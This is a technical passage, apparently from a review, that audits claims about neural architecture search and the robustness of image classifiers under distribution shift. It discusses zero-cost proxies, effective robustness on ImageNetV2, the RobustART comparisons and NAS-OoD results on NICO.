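Across the three search spaces, Ho and colleagues found that accuracy on clean data did not strongly predict accuracy under distribution shift. Of the eight datasets, the relationship was strongest on ImageNet-P, where the images change only slightly.

This result can hold alongside that of Taori and colleagues, whose reference line predicted accuracy on natural shifts closely from clean accuracy, because their networks covered a much wider span of clean accuracy. All 1,000 architectures from Autoformer-Base lie within 0.56 points of one another. A strong overall trend gives little information about pairs that close together, just as height predicts weight well in a whole population but poorly among people whose heights are all within a centimeter of each other. An architecture search usually has to choose between close candidates.

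To test selection more directly, Ho and colleagues divided the range of parameter counts into 30 equal intervals and picked the architecture with the highest clean accuracy in each. They call these the Pareto architectures for clean accuracy. On shifted data, most of them scored below other architectures of similar size.

That result is less surprising than it sounds. With 1,000 architectures and 30 intervals, each winner beat about 32 others on average, often by a very small margin. The best shifted accuracy in an interval is also partly due to chance, so almost any selection rule would look suboptimal next to it. Comparing each winner with the average architecture in its interval would be more informative. If the winners beat that average on shifted data, clean accuracy is still useful for selection, even though it doesn't pick the best architecture.

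### Are wider transformers more robust?

Of the four attributes, embedding dimension had the strongest relationship with accuracy under distribution shift. Ho and colleagues report an average τ of 0.19 for depth, 0.09 for MLP ratio and 0.07 for number of heads. When they held the other attributes nearly constant in Autoformer-Small, τ for embedding dimension was 0.65. Embedding dimension also explains the two clusters in that space. Most architectures with an embedding dimension of 320 are in the lower cluster, and most with 384 or 448 are in the upper one.

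The search space gives width an advantage in this comparison. In Autoformer-Small, width varies by 40%, from 320 to 448, while depth only varies from 12 to 14 layers. Each layer's number of heads is chosen separately at random from 5, 6 or 7, so the average over about 13 layers is close to 6 in nearly every architecture. The MLP ratio averages out in the same way. Attributes that vary this little can't affect the ranking much, even if they would have a large effect over a wider range.

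Narrow architectures may also suffer from weight sharing. In Autoformer, a narrow subnetwork uses part of the weights of a wider one, and that part may work less well on its own. Training each network separately avoids this problem. Ho and colleagues did this with variants of ViT-B-32, a standard vision transformer, training them on a 100-class version of ImageNet and comparing them on ImageNet-R.

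| Network | Change | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | None | 87.53 | 41.58% |
| Wider | Width 768 to 840 | 98.64 | 48.28% |
| More heads | 12 to 128 heads | 87.53 | 43.47% |
| Larger MLP | MLP ratio 4 to 5 | 101.70 | 42.61% |
| Deeper | 12 to 16 layers | 115.88 | 37.80% |
| ViT-L-32 | Wider and deeper, with more heads | 305.61 | 44.33% |

The wider network beat variants with more parameters, so size alone can't explain its lead. But a gain of 6.7 points is very large for a 9% increase in width. ViT-L-32 has a width of 1,024 and still scored lower, perhaps because its extra depth hurt. Transformers can be sensitive to training settings on a dataset this small, so the deeper network's poor score could reflect settings that suit shallow networks. Each result also appears to come from a single training run. Without clean accuracy for all the networks,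 one can't tell whether widening improved robustness or made the network a better classifier in general.

The comparison with Swin, another family of transformers, is better matched. Swin-T has 28.29 million parameters and scored 46.22%. A wider version has 49.91 million and scored 48.28%, while Swin-S, which is deeper instead of wider, has 49.60 million and scored 47.77%. At nearly equal size, the wider model therefore led by only 0.51 points. Even if the test used all 30,000 ImageNet-R images, the standard error of a difference between two such scores would be about 0.4 points, before accounting for both models being tested on the same images or for random variation between training runs.

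The widened ViT and the widened Swin both scored 48.28%. The identical scores could be a coincidence or a copying error, which is one more reason to repeat the experiment.

Ho and colleagues suggest that wider networks learn more from fine detail such as edges and texture. They filtered the ImageNet-R images by how much fine detail they contain and tested 1,000 architectures on the filtered images. Greater width improved accuracy, and the other attributes did not. The unfiltered images showed the same pattern, so this result is consistent with the explanation but adds little support for it.

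It seems reasonable to test whether width affects robustness, and to control for it. An audit of a transformer search should include random architectures of the same width as the one the search selected. Otherwise, a search that merely picked the widest option would appear to have found a robust design.

### Zero-cost proxies

Testing thousands of trained networks takes a lot of computation, and training them takes even more. Zero-cost proxies avoid both by scoring untrained networks. According to the 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search*, a proxy often takes less than five seconds per architecture. Most proxies need one small batch of images, and some need only the starting weights or the number of parameters.

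Two of the proxies come from a theory of robustness. The first uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of the network changes when each input value changes slightly. For output $c$ and input value $d$, the entry is $J_{cd}=\partial f_c/\partial x_d$. If $\varepsilon$ is a small change to the image $x$, then:

$$f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x)\approx J\varepsilon,\qquad \|J\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{c,d}J_{cd}^2}$$

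The quantity on the right, the Frobenius norm, summarizes the size of the whole table. It has a direct link to noise. If $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, independent for each input value, output $c$ changes by $\sum_d J_{cd}\varepsilon_d$, which has variance $\sigma^2\sum_d J_{cd}^2$. Adding up the outputs gives:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\varepsilon\|^2=\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$$

A network with a small Jacobian norm therefore has outputs that change little under weak noise. The norm measures only stability, so a network that gives the same answer for every image has a norm of zero. The approximation also fails for large changes to an image, such as heavy fog or strong blur.

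The second proxy uses the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss $L$ with respect to the input, $H_{ij}=\partial^2L/\partial x_i\partial x_j$. With $g$ for the gradient of the loss:

$$L(x+\varepsilon)\approx L(x)+g^{\top}\varepsilon+\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^{\top}H\varepsilon$$

For a change of length $r$, the last term is at most $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}r^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$ (assuming it is positive). If $\lambda_{\max}$ is large, the loss curves upward steeply in some direction. Because the measure describes the worst direction, it is more closely related to adversarial attacks than to corruptions.

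Jung and colleagues calculated both measures for all 6,466 networks, using 10 batches of 256 images. Both tracked accuracy well under weak attacks and less well under stronger ones, as expected of approximations that hold for small changes. The team ran the calculation on both trained and untrained networks. The trained version may be useful for analysis, but it isn't a zero-cost proxy because it requires training the network first.

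Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, combined 15 proxies to predict accuracy in the same space. They fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to 80% of the architectures and tested it on the rest. Their measure was $R^2$, the share of the variation that the predictions explain. A value of 1 is perfect, and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

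| Predicted accuracy | All 15 proxies | Single most important proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| One-step attack (FGSM) | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Iterative attack (PGD) | 0.65 | -0.31 |
| Adaptive iterative attack (APGD) | 0.66 | 0.002 |
| Attack without gradients (Square) | 0.75 | 0.16 |

One proxy was enough to predict clean accuracy fairly well, but predicting robust accuracy required many. The forest also learned from more than 5,000 trained and tested networks, which take substantial computation to produce. These results concern adversarial attacks, so they don't show whether the same combination would predict accuracy under corruption, though the dataset contains the corruption results needed to test this.

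### How well proxies predict shifted accuracy

Ho and colleagues compared nine proxies with the measured accuracy of their 3,000 transformers. Two of the nine are simple counts of parameters and of FLOPs, the arithmetic operations needed to process an image. The table gives the average τ, with the reported spread after each figure for shifted data.

| Proxy | Originally developed for | τ with clean accuracy | τ with shifted accuracy |
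|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | – | 0.46 | 0.360 ± 0.23 |
| FLOPs | – | 0.47 | 0.354 ± 0.23 |
| DSS | Clean accuracy of transformers | 0.42 | 0.342 ± 0.24 |
| AutoProx-A | Clean accuracy of transformers | 0.40 | 0.330 ± 0.24 |
| CRoZe | Adversarial robustness of convolutional networks | 0.38 | 0.295 ± 0.22 |
| SNIP | Clean accuracy of convolutional networks | 0.38 | 0.289 ± 0.23 |
| GraSP | Clean accuracy of convolutional networks | 0.15 | 0.121 ± 0.16 |
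| MeCo | Clean accuracy of convolutional networks | 0.14 | 0.098 ± 0.08 |
| Jacobian | Adversarial robustness of convolutional networks | 0.11 | 0.084 ± 0.12 |

A τ of 0.36 means that, ignoring ties, ranking by parameter count identifies the better of two randomly chosen architectures (1 + 0.36)/2 = 68% of the time. The figure is about 65% for CRoZe and 54% for the Jacobian proxy, which is barely better than chance.

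Ho and colleagues conclude that simple counts outperform the more complex proxies, but the differences among the leading proxies are too small to support a firm order. On average, parameter count is ahead of FLOPs by 0.006 and DSS by 0.018, while the values vary by about 0.23 between datasets and search spaces. Because every proxy was tested on the same datasets, one could still be consistently better than another despite this spread, so the results for each dataset are more informative. FLOPs did better than parameter count on five of the eight datasets, despite its lower average. Parameter count beat DSS on six and CRoZe on seven. Its lead over CRoZe therefore looks fairly consistent, while the order of parameter count and FLOPs is undecided.

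All eight datasets use the same 3,000 architectures and three supernets, however, so they are not independent tests. On ImageNet-R, parameter count had an average τ of 0.477 with a spread of 0.418. If that spread is a standard deviation over the three search spaces, τ must have been below 0.25 in at least one of them. Adding a fourth search space could easily change the top of the ranking.

The type of shift matters even more. AutoProx-A led on ImageNet-A with a τ of 0.605, but all nine proxies had slightly negative values on ImageNet-D, between -0.009 and -0.086. Ho and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet-D keeping only very hard generated images, some of them distorted or unrealistic. But ImageNet-A's images were also selected for being hard, so filtering can't be the whole explanation.

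Recent work on clean accuracy gives another reason not to assume that a proxy that works in one search space will work in another. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) reports that every proxy it tested had a much lower correlation with accuracy on NAS-Bench-101, a larger space of convolutional cells, than on NAS-Bench-201. In the study by Lukasik and colleagues, the most important proxy for clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was jacov, a Jacobian-based score. *CoRA-NAS* (2026), which combines several proxies, excludes jacov on NAS-Bench-101 because it tends to rank architectures in the opposite order to the other proxies.

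*LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks* (2026) compares 13 proxies on 200 random NAS-Bench-201 architectures, with and without simulated noise in optical hardware. The noise affects the network's calculations, not the images, so the comparison doesn't show how the proxies perform on shifted data.

### Using a proxy in an audit

A proxy can help decide which architectures to test. If an auditor can test only 200, dividing the space into size groups and drawing at random from each will cover small and large networks evenly. An auditor looking for unusually robust architectures could choose half of the 200 by highest proxy score. The other half should be drawn at random, because architectures chosen by a proxy don't represent the whole space, and testing only those would bias estimates of the proxy's accuracy.

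Parameter count and FLOPs are also useful baselines. If a search guided by a complex proxy selects an architecture that is no better under shift than the largest one in the space, the proxy has added nothing. To check whether the proxy adds anything beyond size, the auditor can calculate τ separately within groups of architectures with similar parameter counts.

A proxy score can't replace measured accuracy. At a τ of 0.36, almost a third of all pairs of architectures are in the wrong order, and the architectures at the top of a search are usually closer in accuracy than a random pair. Showing that a network is robust requires training it and testing it on shifted images.

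Choosing a proxy by its results on the final test would be another form of leakage. *CoRA-NAS* treats the scores of a rival method, LIBRA-NAS, as an upper bound rather than a fair result because LIBRA-NAS uses the true accuracies to pick its proxies for each search space. Trying nine proxies on ImageNet-R and reporting the best one would have the same flaw.

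## Comparing searched networks with hand-designed ones

On natural shifts, searched networks lose about as much accuracy as hand-designed networks with the same clean accuracy. The evidence on common corruptions is weaker. In a large 2021 comparison that used nearly the same training recipe for every network, the top five networks under corruption were all hand-designed, but the recipe suited some architectures much better than others.

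### Natural shifts

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reports results for seven versions of NASNet and PNASNet, two families of networks built from searched cells, and for dozens of hand-designed networks. The figures below are for the main version of ImageNetV2, on which networks lost an average of 11.8 points, compared with 3.2 on the easier Threshold0.7 version.

A straight line predicts accuracy on the new images from clean accuracy, both in percent:

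$$\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{clean})=1.11\cdot\mathrm{acc}_{clean}-20.2$$

The table gives effective robustness relative to this line.

| Network | Design | Clean accuracy | ImageNetV2 accuracy | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet mobile | Searched | 74.1 | 61.6 | 62.1 | -0.5 |
| PNASNet mobile | Searched | 74.1 | 60.9 | 62.1 | -1.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | By hand | 74.4 | 62.2 | 62.4 | -0.2 |
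| VGG-19 with batch normalization | By hand | 74.2 | 61.9 | 62.2 | -0.3 |
| NASNet large | Searched | 82.5 | 72.2 | 71.4 | +0.8 |
| PNASNet large | Searched | 82.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | +0.4 |
| SENet-154 | By hand | 81.3 | 70.5 | 70.0 | +0.5 |
| PolyNet | By hand | 80.9 | 70.3 | 69.6 | +0.7 |

NASNet mobile, a searched network, and DenseNet-121, a hand-designed one, have similar accuracy. For NASNet mobile, the line predicts 1.11 × 74.1 − 20.2 = 62.05%, so its effective robustness is 61.6 − 62.05 = −0.45 points. For DenseNet-121, the prediction is 62.38% and the effective robustness is −0.18 points. NASNet mobile scores 0.6 points lower on ImageNetV2, but its lower clean accuracy explains about half of that, leaving a 0.27-point difference in effective robustness.

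A difference of 0.27 points is too small to mean much. Even if one network were right and the other wrong on only a tenth of the 10,000 ImageNetV2 images, the paired standard error would be about 0.3 points. The published slope is also rounded, which could move either prediction by almost 0.4 points. But rounding moves both predictions by nearly the same amount when the networks have similar accuracy, so the difference between them is more reliable than either prediction alone.

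A second published copy of NASNet mobile has a clean accuracy of 74.0%, almost the same as the first copy's, but it scored only 60.8% on ImageNetV2. The two copies differ in effective robustness by 0.7 points, more than the first copy differs from DenseNet-121, so such differences are weak evidence about architecture. The copies come from different software collections, and their weights or image preprocessing may differ.

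The three mobile versions average 0.9 points below the line, while the six hand-designed networks with clean accuracy between 73.3% and 74.4% average 0.2 points below it. This could be a real disadvantage, but the three versions come from only two searched architectures. The four large versions average 0.6 points above the line, the same as SENet-154 and PolyNet. These large versions also have the four highest clean accuracies of all the networks, so they helped set the top end of the line they are compared with.

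### What the trend line means for claims of robustness

A searched network can do much better on shifted data than an older hand-designed one without being a more robust design. PNASNet large beats ResNet-152 by 5.2 points on ImageNetV2 (72.2% compared with 67.0%). Its clean accuracy is 4.6 points higher, and the linear fit of ImageNetV2 accuracy against clean accuracy has a slope of 1.11, so the difference in clean accuracy alone predicts a lead of 5.1 points.

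The effect is stronger on CIFAR-10, where many searches take place. The same researchers collected 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and found a slope of 1.69. A search that raises clean accuracy by one point should raise accuracy on the new images by about 1.7 points, which shrinks the accuracy gap by about 0.7 points. A smaller gap is therefore no evidence that the searched design is unusually robust.

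Taori and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 78 ordinarily trained networks, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, a family that began with a searched network. They found that changing the architecture did not substantially improve robustness beyond what higher clean accuracy would predict. Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ObjectNet slightly less well than on ImageNetV2 ($r^2$ = 0.95 compared with 1.00), so architecture may matter slightly more on ObjectNet.

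A simple model shows how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty $t$, and difficulty in the clean test set follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$. Each network has a skill $s$ and classifies an image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-t)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the images gives:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{clean}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu_1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}\right)$$

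The shifted test set has its own mean $\mu_2$ and variance $\sigma_2^2$. Eliminating $s$ from the two formulas gives a straight line on a rescaled axis:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{shift})=u\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{clean})+v,\qquad u=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+1}{\sigma_2^2+1}},\quad v=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

In this model, a search that increases $s$ can only move the network along the line. A network could leave the line only if different images were difficult for it than for other networks, and a single skill number can't represent that difference. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* presents the model as an illustration, not the true explanation.

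A claim that a search found a more robust design should therefore rest on effective robustness larger than the ordinary scatter around the line. Hand-designed networks with clean accuracies between 70% and 82% range from about 1.2 points below the ImageNetV2 line to 0.7 above it. The seven searched versions cover almost exactly the same range.

### How RobustART compared networks

For common corruptions, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) ran the largest comparison with controlled training, *RobustART*. They trained 49 existing architectures on ImageNet and sampled another 1,200 from supernets. The project took about 20 GPU-years.

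All 49 networks trained for up to 100 epochs with the same batch size and the same simple augmentation (random crops, flips and color changes). Convolutional networks used stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which process image patches with fully connected layers, fail to train with SGD, so they used AdamW with a much smaller learning rate.

Tang and colleagues tested three kinds of noise:

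- *Adversarial noise* comes from nine attacks, each at three strengths.
- *Natural noise* is their name for ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O.
- *System noise* comes from software. The ImageNet-S test set contains the ImageNet validation images opened with three decoding programs and resized with seven methods. The measure is how much a network's accuracy varies between them.

System noise is a practical form of distribution shift, since a company may train a network with one image library and run it with another. The name "natural noise" is misleading for an audit because the group includes ImageNet-C, which consists of synthetic corruptions. Of the group's four test sets, only ImageNet-A measures accuracy on unmodified photographs, and it was filtered with ResNet-50 networks.

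The 1,200 supernet samples can't show whether searched networks are more robust than hand-designed ones. Tang and colleagues trained three supernets, one based on MobileNetV3 and two on ResNet blocks, and drew architectures from them at random instead of selecting them by search. The samples also inherited their weights from the supernets, so comparing them with the 49 separately trained networks would mix the effects of architecture and weight sharing. Tang and colleagues used half of the samples to test the effect of size and the other half to vary one feature at a time, such as depth or the size of the input image.

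The useful comparison is within the group of 49 architectures that Tang and colleagues call human-designed. Fifteen of them belong to RegNetX, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, three families that are listed elsewhere in the paper as NAS models. RegNetX is a borderline case, because its designers refined a whole space of networks instead of searching for a single best one. The larger EfficientNets are scaled-up versions of one searched network.

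### Results by family and size

The table lists the five best networks on each test, in order.

| Test | Top five | Searched networks among them |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101, RegNetX-6400M, ResNet-152, Swin-B | RegNetX-6400M |
| ImageNet-C | ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101, ResNet-152, ResNet-101, RepVGG-B3 | None |
| ImageNet-P | ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101, ResNet-152, RepVGG-B3, ResNet-101 | None |
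| ImageNet-A | Swin-B, ResNeXt-101, Swin-S, RegNetX-6400M, ResNet-152 | RegNetX-6400M |
| ImageNet-S | EfficientNet-B4, DenseNet-201, ResNeXt-50, ResNeXt-101, ResNet-152 | EfficientNet-B4 |

The absence of searched networks from the ImageNet-C list is weaker evidence than it looks. If the 49 networks were ranked at random, there would be about a 15% chance that none of the 15 searched networks would appear in the top five. Several of the 15 are also small networks built for phones, which were unlikely to outperform a ResNeXt-101.

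RegNetX-6400M ranked third on clean images but fell out of the top five on ImageNet-C, where ResNet-101 and RepVGG-B3 overtook it despite their lower clean accuracy. It ranked above ResNet-152 on both clean images and ImageNet-A. This fits the idea that some searched networks lose more accuracy than hand-designed ones under corruption but not on natural photographs. However, rankings don't show how large the differences are, and retraining could easily reorder networks with similar accuracy.

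EfficientNet-B4 ranks first on ImageNet-S, possibly because its larger input images lose less detail when software resizes them. Input size increases with model size in the EfficientNet family (224 pixels across for B0, 240 for B1, 260 for B2 and so on).

Tang and colleagues found that, among networks of comparable size, convolutional networks were more robust to natural and system noise, while transformers and MLP-Mixers were more robust to adversarial noise. Swin, a transformer that compares patches within local windows, behaved more like a convolutional network. People designed networks of all these types, so these differences between layer types don't show whether automated search affects robustness.

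In most families, larger networks were more accurate on clean images and more robust. The clearest exceptions were MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2. Of these, only MobileNetV3 came from a search, so the exceptions seem to be related to lightweight design rather than search. Within each supernet, larger sampled networks were also more robust to natural noise. The effects of input size and filter size on this robustness were unclear.

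### Pretraining and augmentation can outweigh architecture

Tang and colleagues define their ImageNet-C score as 1 − mCE, so higher is better, but their numbers don't fit this definition well. ResNet-50 scores 41.4, which would mean an mCE of 58.6%, but Hendrycks and Dietterich reported 76.7% for a ResNet-50. Yang, Shi and colleagues measured a plain accuracy of 39.2% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, so the scores may be accuracies. Comparisons between networks are useful either way.

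In one controlled experiment, Tang and colleagues pretrained two networks for 100 epochs on ImageNet-21K, which has 14.2 million images in 21,841 classes. They then trained both for another 30 epochs on the standard ImageNet training set and compared them with versions trained only on standard ImageNet.

| Network | ImageNet-C score, no pretraining | ImageNet-C score, pretrained | ImageNet-A accuracy, no pretraining | ImageNet-A accuracy, pretrained |
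|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.4 | 42.7 | 2.1 | 8.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 30.0 | 50.2 | 3.9 | 23.1 |

On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 leads the vision transformer ViT-B/16 by 11.4 points when neither is pretrained, but trails it by 7.5 points when both are. An auditor who downloaded a pretrained ViT-B/16 and compared it with a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet would find the ViT ahead by 8.8 points and might attribute that lead to the architecture rather than the pretraining.

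People designed both networks, so the experiment shows how large the effect of pretraining can be but not whether searched networks benefit more from it. The cause of the gain is also uncertain, because 100 epochs on ImageNet-21K, which has about eleven times as many images as the standard training set, means far more training.

Other changes to the recipe had large effects on the same transformer:

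| Training of ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared recipe | 66.7 | 30.0 |
| Shared recipe with dropout, which switches off random units during training | – | 40.5 |
| A recipe developed for transformers | 75.1 | 41.5 |
| Shared recipe with equal numbers of clean and attacked images | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Shared recipe with ImageNet-21K pretraining | – | 50.2 |

The shared recipe, with its light augmentation, favored ResNet-50. With a recipe developed for transformers, ViT-B/16 scores the same as ResNet-50 does with the shared recipe. Tang and colleagues would object, with some justification, that this comparison is unfair to ResNet-50, because the transformer recipe includes stronger augmentation. The augmentation method AugMix alone raised ResNet-50 from 41.4 to 44.3. But it raised an MLP-Mixer much more, from 26.6 to 40.3, which cut ResNet-50's lead from 14.8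 points to 4.0.

The same problem affects MobileNetV3, a searched network. Changing the optimizer for the largest MobileNetV3 from SGD to AdamW raised its clean accuracy from 69.2% to 73.6% and its ImageNet-C score from 30.2 to 36.5. The same change usually made ResNet and RegNetX less robust. Training all convolutional networks with SGD therefore put MobileNetV3 at a disadvantage of about six points on ImageNet-C, enough to decide a comparison with a hand-designed network of similar size.

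Training data also affect robustness to natural shifts, though less predictably. Taori and colleagues report an effective robustness of 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 points for ResNeXt networks trained on a billion Instagram photographs. EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million extra images, reached 1.1 points. This result can't be credited to the network's origin in architecture search, since hand-designed networks gained more from other data. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2, so a large dataset doesn't guarantee a gain.

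The kind of data may matter more than the number of images. When Taori and colleagues cut the ImageNet training set to as little as 1/32 of its size, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. Training on some larger and more varied datasets did change effective robustness. They caution that the amount of data might start to affect effective robustness only above the size of ImageNet, which the experiment with smaller training sets could not test.

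### Why adversarial comparisons don't settle the question

In *On Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues compared searched and hand-designed networks under attack. On CIFAR-10, the best hand-designed network kept 26.2% accuracy under PGD, a strong attack that takes many small steps, and the best searched one kept 11.1%. Under a weaker one-step attack, the best searched network was ahead, 66.1% to 53.5%. On ImageNet, EfficientNet-B4 beat every hand-designed network tested under PGD. Even without natural shift, which kind of network is more robust depends on the attack and the dataset. The networks also did not share a training recipe.

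Robustness to adversarial attacks does not predict accuracy on new photographs. Among networks with a robustness treatment or extra training data, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 between effective robustness under these attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks also had almost exactly the accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images that the trend for ordinary networks predicts. In RobustART, ViT-B/16 beat ResNeXt-101 under a strong set of attacks but lost to it on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C.

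### The case for each side and the missing comparison

The best argument for searched networks is practical. In 2019, the four large versions of NASNet and PNASNet had the highest accuracy on ImageNetV2 of all the networks tested, so they were a good choice for anyone who only wanted the fewest mistakes. They also had high clean accuracy without a larger drop under shift.

The argument against searched networks rests on smaller effects. The mobile versions fall slightly below the ImageNetV2 line, and RegNetX-6400M drops in the ImageNet-C ranking, but training could explain both. Current evidence suggests no difference between searched and hand-designed networks on natural shifts when clean accuracy is equal, but leaves the question open for corruptions.

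Neither large study compares searched and hand-designed networks of matching size and training recipe on an unfiltered natural shift. The ImageNetV2 results mostly come from published weights with different recipes and sizes. RobustART has a mostly shared recipe and networks of many sizes, which allows a reasonable comparison on ImageNet-C, but its only natural test of accuracy is ImageNet-A, which is filtered. Two smaller comparisons don't meet these conditions either. *NAS-OoD* compares its searched network with a ResNet-18 without all the necessary controls, and Ho and colleagues tested widened ViT and Swin networks, which are hand-made variants.

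The ImageNetV2 and RobustART networks also date from 2021 or earlier. Dünkel and colleagues compared the more recent ConvNeXt and DeiT3 in 2025, but both are hand-designed.

An auditor could narrow the gap without training anything, because Tang and colleagues released the weights of their networks. The auditor would run all 49 networks on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, fit a trend line to the 34 hand-designed ones, and calculate the effective robustness of the 15 searched ones. Comparing pairs of searched and hand-designed networks of similar size would then show whether any difference remains. But the 15 searched networks belong to only three families, so they would provide closer to three independent observations about architecture search than 15.

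## Auditing searches that aim at shifted accuracy

An ordinary search ranks candidates on clean validation images, so it finds robust architectures only to the extent that clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy. Some searches replace or extend that score. NAS-OoD scores candidates on generated images that differ from the training data. GeNAS and FlatNAS favor networks whose loss changes little under random changes to the weights. CRoZe favors untrained networks that respond similarly to clean and perturbed images.

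An audit of such a search has to find out how much of its accuracy comes from the new score, because published gains also include the effects of the search space, the optimizer and the training. Where the published controls allow an estimate, the new score adds between about half a point and five points of shifted accuracy, but none of these estimates has an error bar.

### How NAS-OoD works

Bai and colleagues based NAS-OoD on differentiable search, which normally adjusts the architecture parameters α on held-out images from the training distribution. NAS-OoD adjusts them on images from a generator $G$, a small network that takes a training image and a domain label and returns an altered image. The training images come from several known domains, and the label $\tilde k$ stands for a new, artificial domain. The objective is:

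$$\min_{\alpha}\max_{G}L_{val}\big(w^*(\alpha),\alpha,G(x,\tilde k)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w}L_{train}(w,\alpha,x)$$

The weights $w$ minimize the loss on the original images $x$. Training the generator raises the supernet's loss on the altered images, and training α lowers it. An exact solution would be too slow, so the algorithm takes one small step at a time. For each batch of training images, it:

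1. makes an altered copy of each image;
2. adjusts the generator to keep the copies recognizable;
3. adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the original images;
4. adjusts the generator to raise the loss on the altered copies;
5. adjusts α to lower the loss on the altered copies.

Without the second step, the generator could raise the loss by returning pure noise, or by turning a dog into a horse while the label still said "dog". Two losses discourage this:

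$$L_{cycle}=\big\|G(G(x_k,\tilde k),k)-x_k\big\|_1,\qquad L_{label}=\mathrm{CE}\big(Y(G(x_k,\tilde k)),y\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is an image from domain $k$ with the correct label $y$. The cycle-consistency loss is the sum of the pixel differences between the original image and the result of passing the altered image back through the generator with its original domain label. The label-preserving loss is the cross-entropy (CE), a standard measure of classification error, of a separate small classifier $Y$ on the altered image. The second step lowers a weighted sum of these two losses.

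Neither loss guarantees a realistic new domain. The information needed to rebuild the original image could survive in a pattern that people can't see. The small classifier was trained on the same data as the supernet, so it may fail on unusual images too. The generator therefore does best with images that the supernet gets wrong and the small classifier gets right, and these might exploit quirks of the supernet. Bai and colleagues show examples with new backgrounds, textures and colors, which is encouraging but doesn't measure how realistic the shift is.

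The weights never train on the altered images, so the generator can affect the final network only through α and its influence on how the weights develop. This makes NAS-OoD a better test of architecture than ordinary augmentation. However, α and $w$ both depend on versions of the same photographs, with no held-out half. When Liu and colleagues pooled the two datasets in DARTS, the resulting cell did worse than random search. NAS-OoD avoids that problem only if the generator changes the images enough.

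### Where the gain on NICO comes from

The most informative results are for NICO, whose training and test images differ in context. NICO has ten animal classes and nine vehicle classes, and the table gives the average accuracy over the two parts.

| Network or search | NICO average (%) | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 75.19 | – |
| Random architectures | 78.68 | 3.49 |
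| DARTS | 79.61 | 0.93 |
| SNAS | 83.00 | 3.39 |
| ISTA-NAS | 83.63 | 0.63 |
| NAS-OoD without the cycle loss | 83.86 | 0.23 |
| NAS-OoD | 85.16 | 1.30 |

SNAS and ISTA-NAS are differentiable searches that use ordinary validation data. SNAS trains a probability distribution over the operations, and ISTA-NAS keeps only a few connections active throughout the search.

NAS-OoD leads the ordinary ResNet-18 by 9.97 points but leads ISTA-NAS, the best ordinary search, by only 1.53. Random architectures close more than a third of the gap to ResNet-18, and moving from random architectures to ISTA-NAS closes another half of it. Network size can't explain the lead, because the searched networks have about 3.1 million parameters and ResNet-18 has 11.7 million.

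Bai and colleagues mainly compare NAS-OoD with training methods for shifted data, all applied to a ResNet-18. The best of these, DecAug, scores 82.67%. ISTA-NAS beats DecAug by about a point without doing anything special to handle shift, so about one point of NAS-OoD's 2.49-point lead over DecAug doesn't depend on the generated images.

The ordinary ResNet-18 may also be a weak baseline. *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Bai, 2022) cites a large comparison in which ordinary training beat most methods designed for several domains after equally careful tuning. The NAS-OoD experiments limited tuning to five trials per method. Augmentation alone closes some of the gap between ordinary training and NAS-OoD. On the vehicle images, ordinary training scored 74.52%, RandAugment 77.84%, and NAS-OoD 81.59%.

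In another experiment, Bai and colleagues trained the ordinary searches with IRM, a penalty meant to favor features that work in every domain. Accuracy fell from 83.63% to 80.09% for ISTA-NAS, and it also fell for DARTS and SNAS. Bai and colleagues suggest that a search may fit the main loss and ignore the penalty. However, the same penalty cut the accuracy of a fixed ResNet-18 by 14.6 points, so IRM may just work poorly on NICO. The result is weak evidence about whether a search needs generated images.

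### Conflicting figures and missing error bars

The NICO results are averages over three runs, with no measure of spread. If each method had three independent runs, a lead of 1.53 points would be distinguishable from chance only if the standard deviation between runs were below about 0.7 points. Removing the cycle loss lowered accuracy by 1.30 points, so that effect is equally uncertain.

The NICO results for random architectures are reported inconsistently, which suggests that the uncertainty is not negligible. The table gives 80.92% on animals and 76.43% on vehicles, but the accompanying text gives 79.45% and 75.70%. The averages differ by 1.10 points, more than two-thirds of NAS-OoD's lead over ISTA-NAS.

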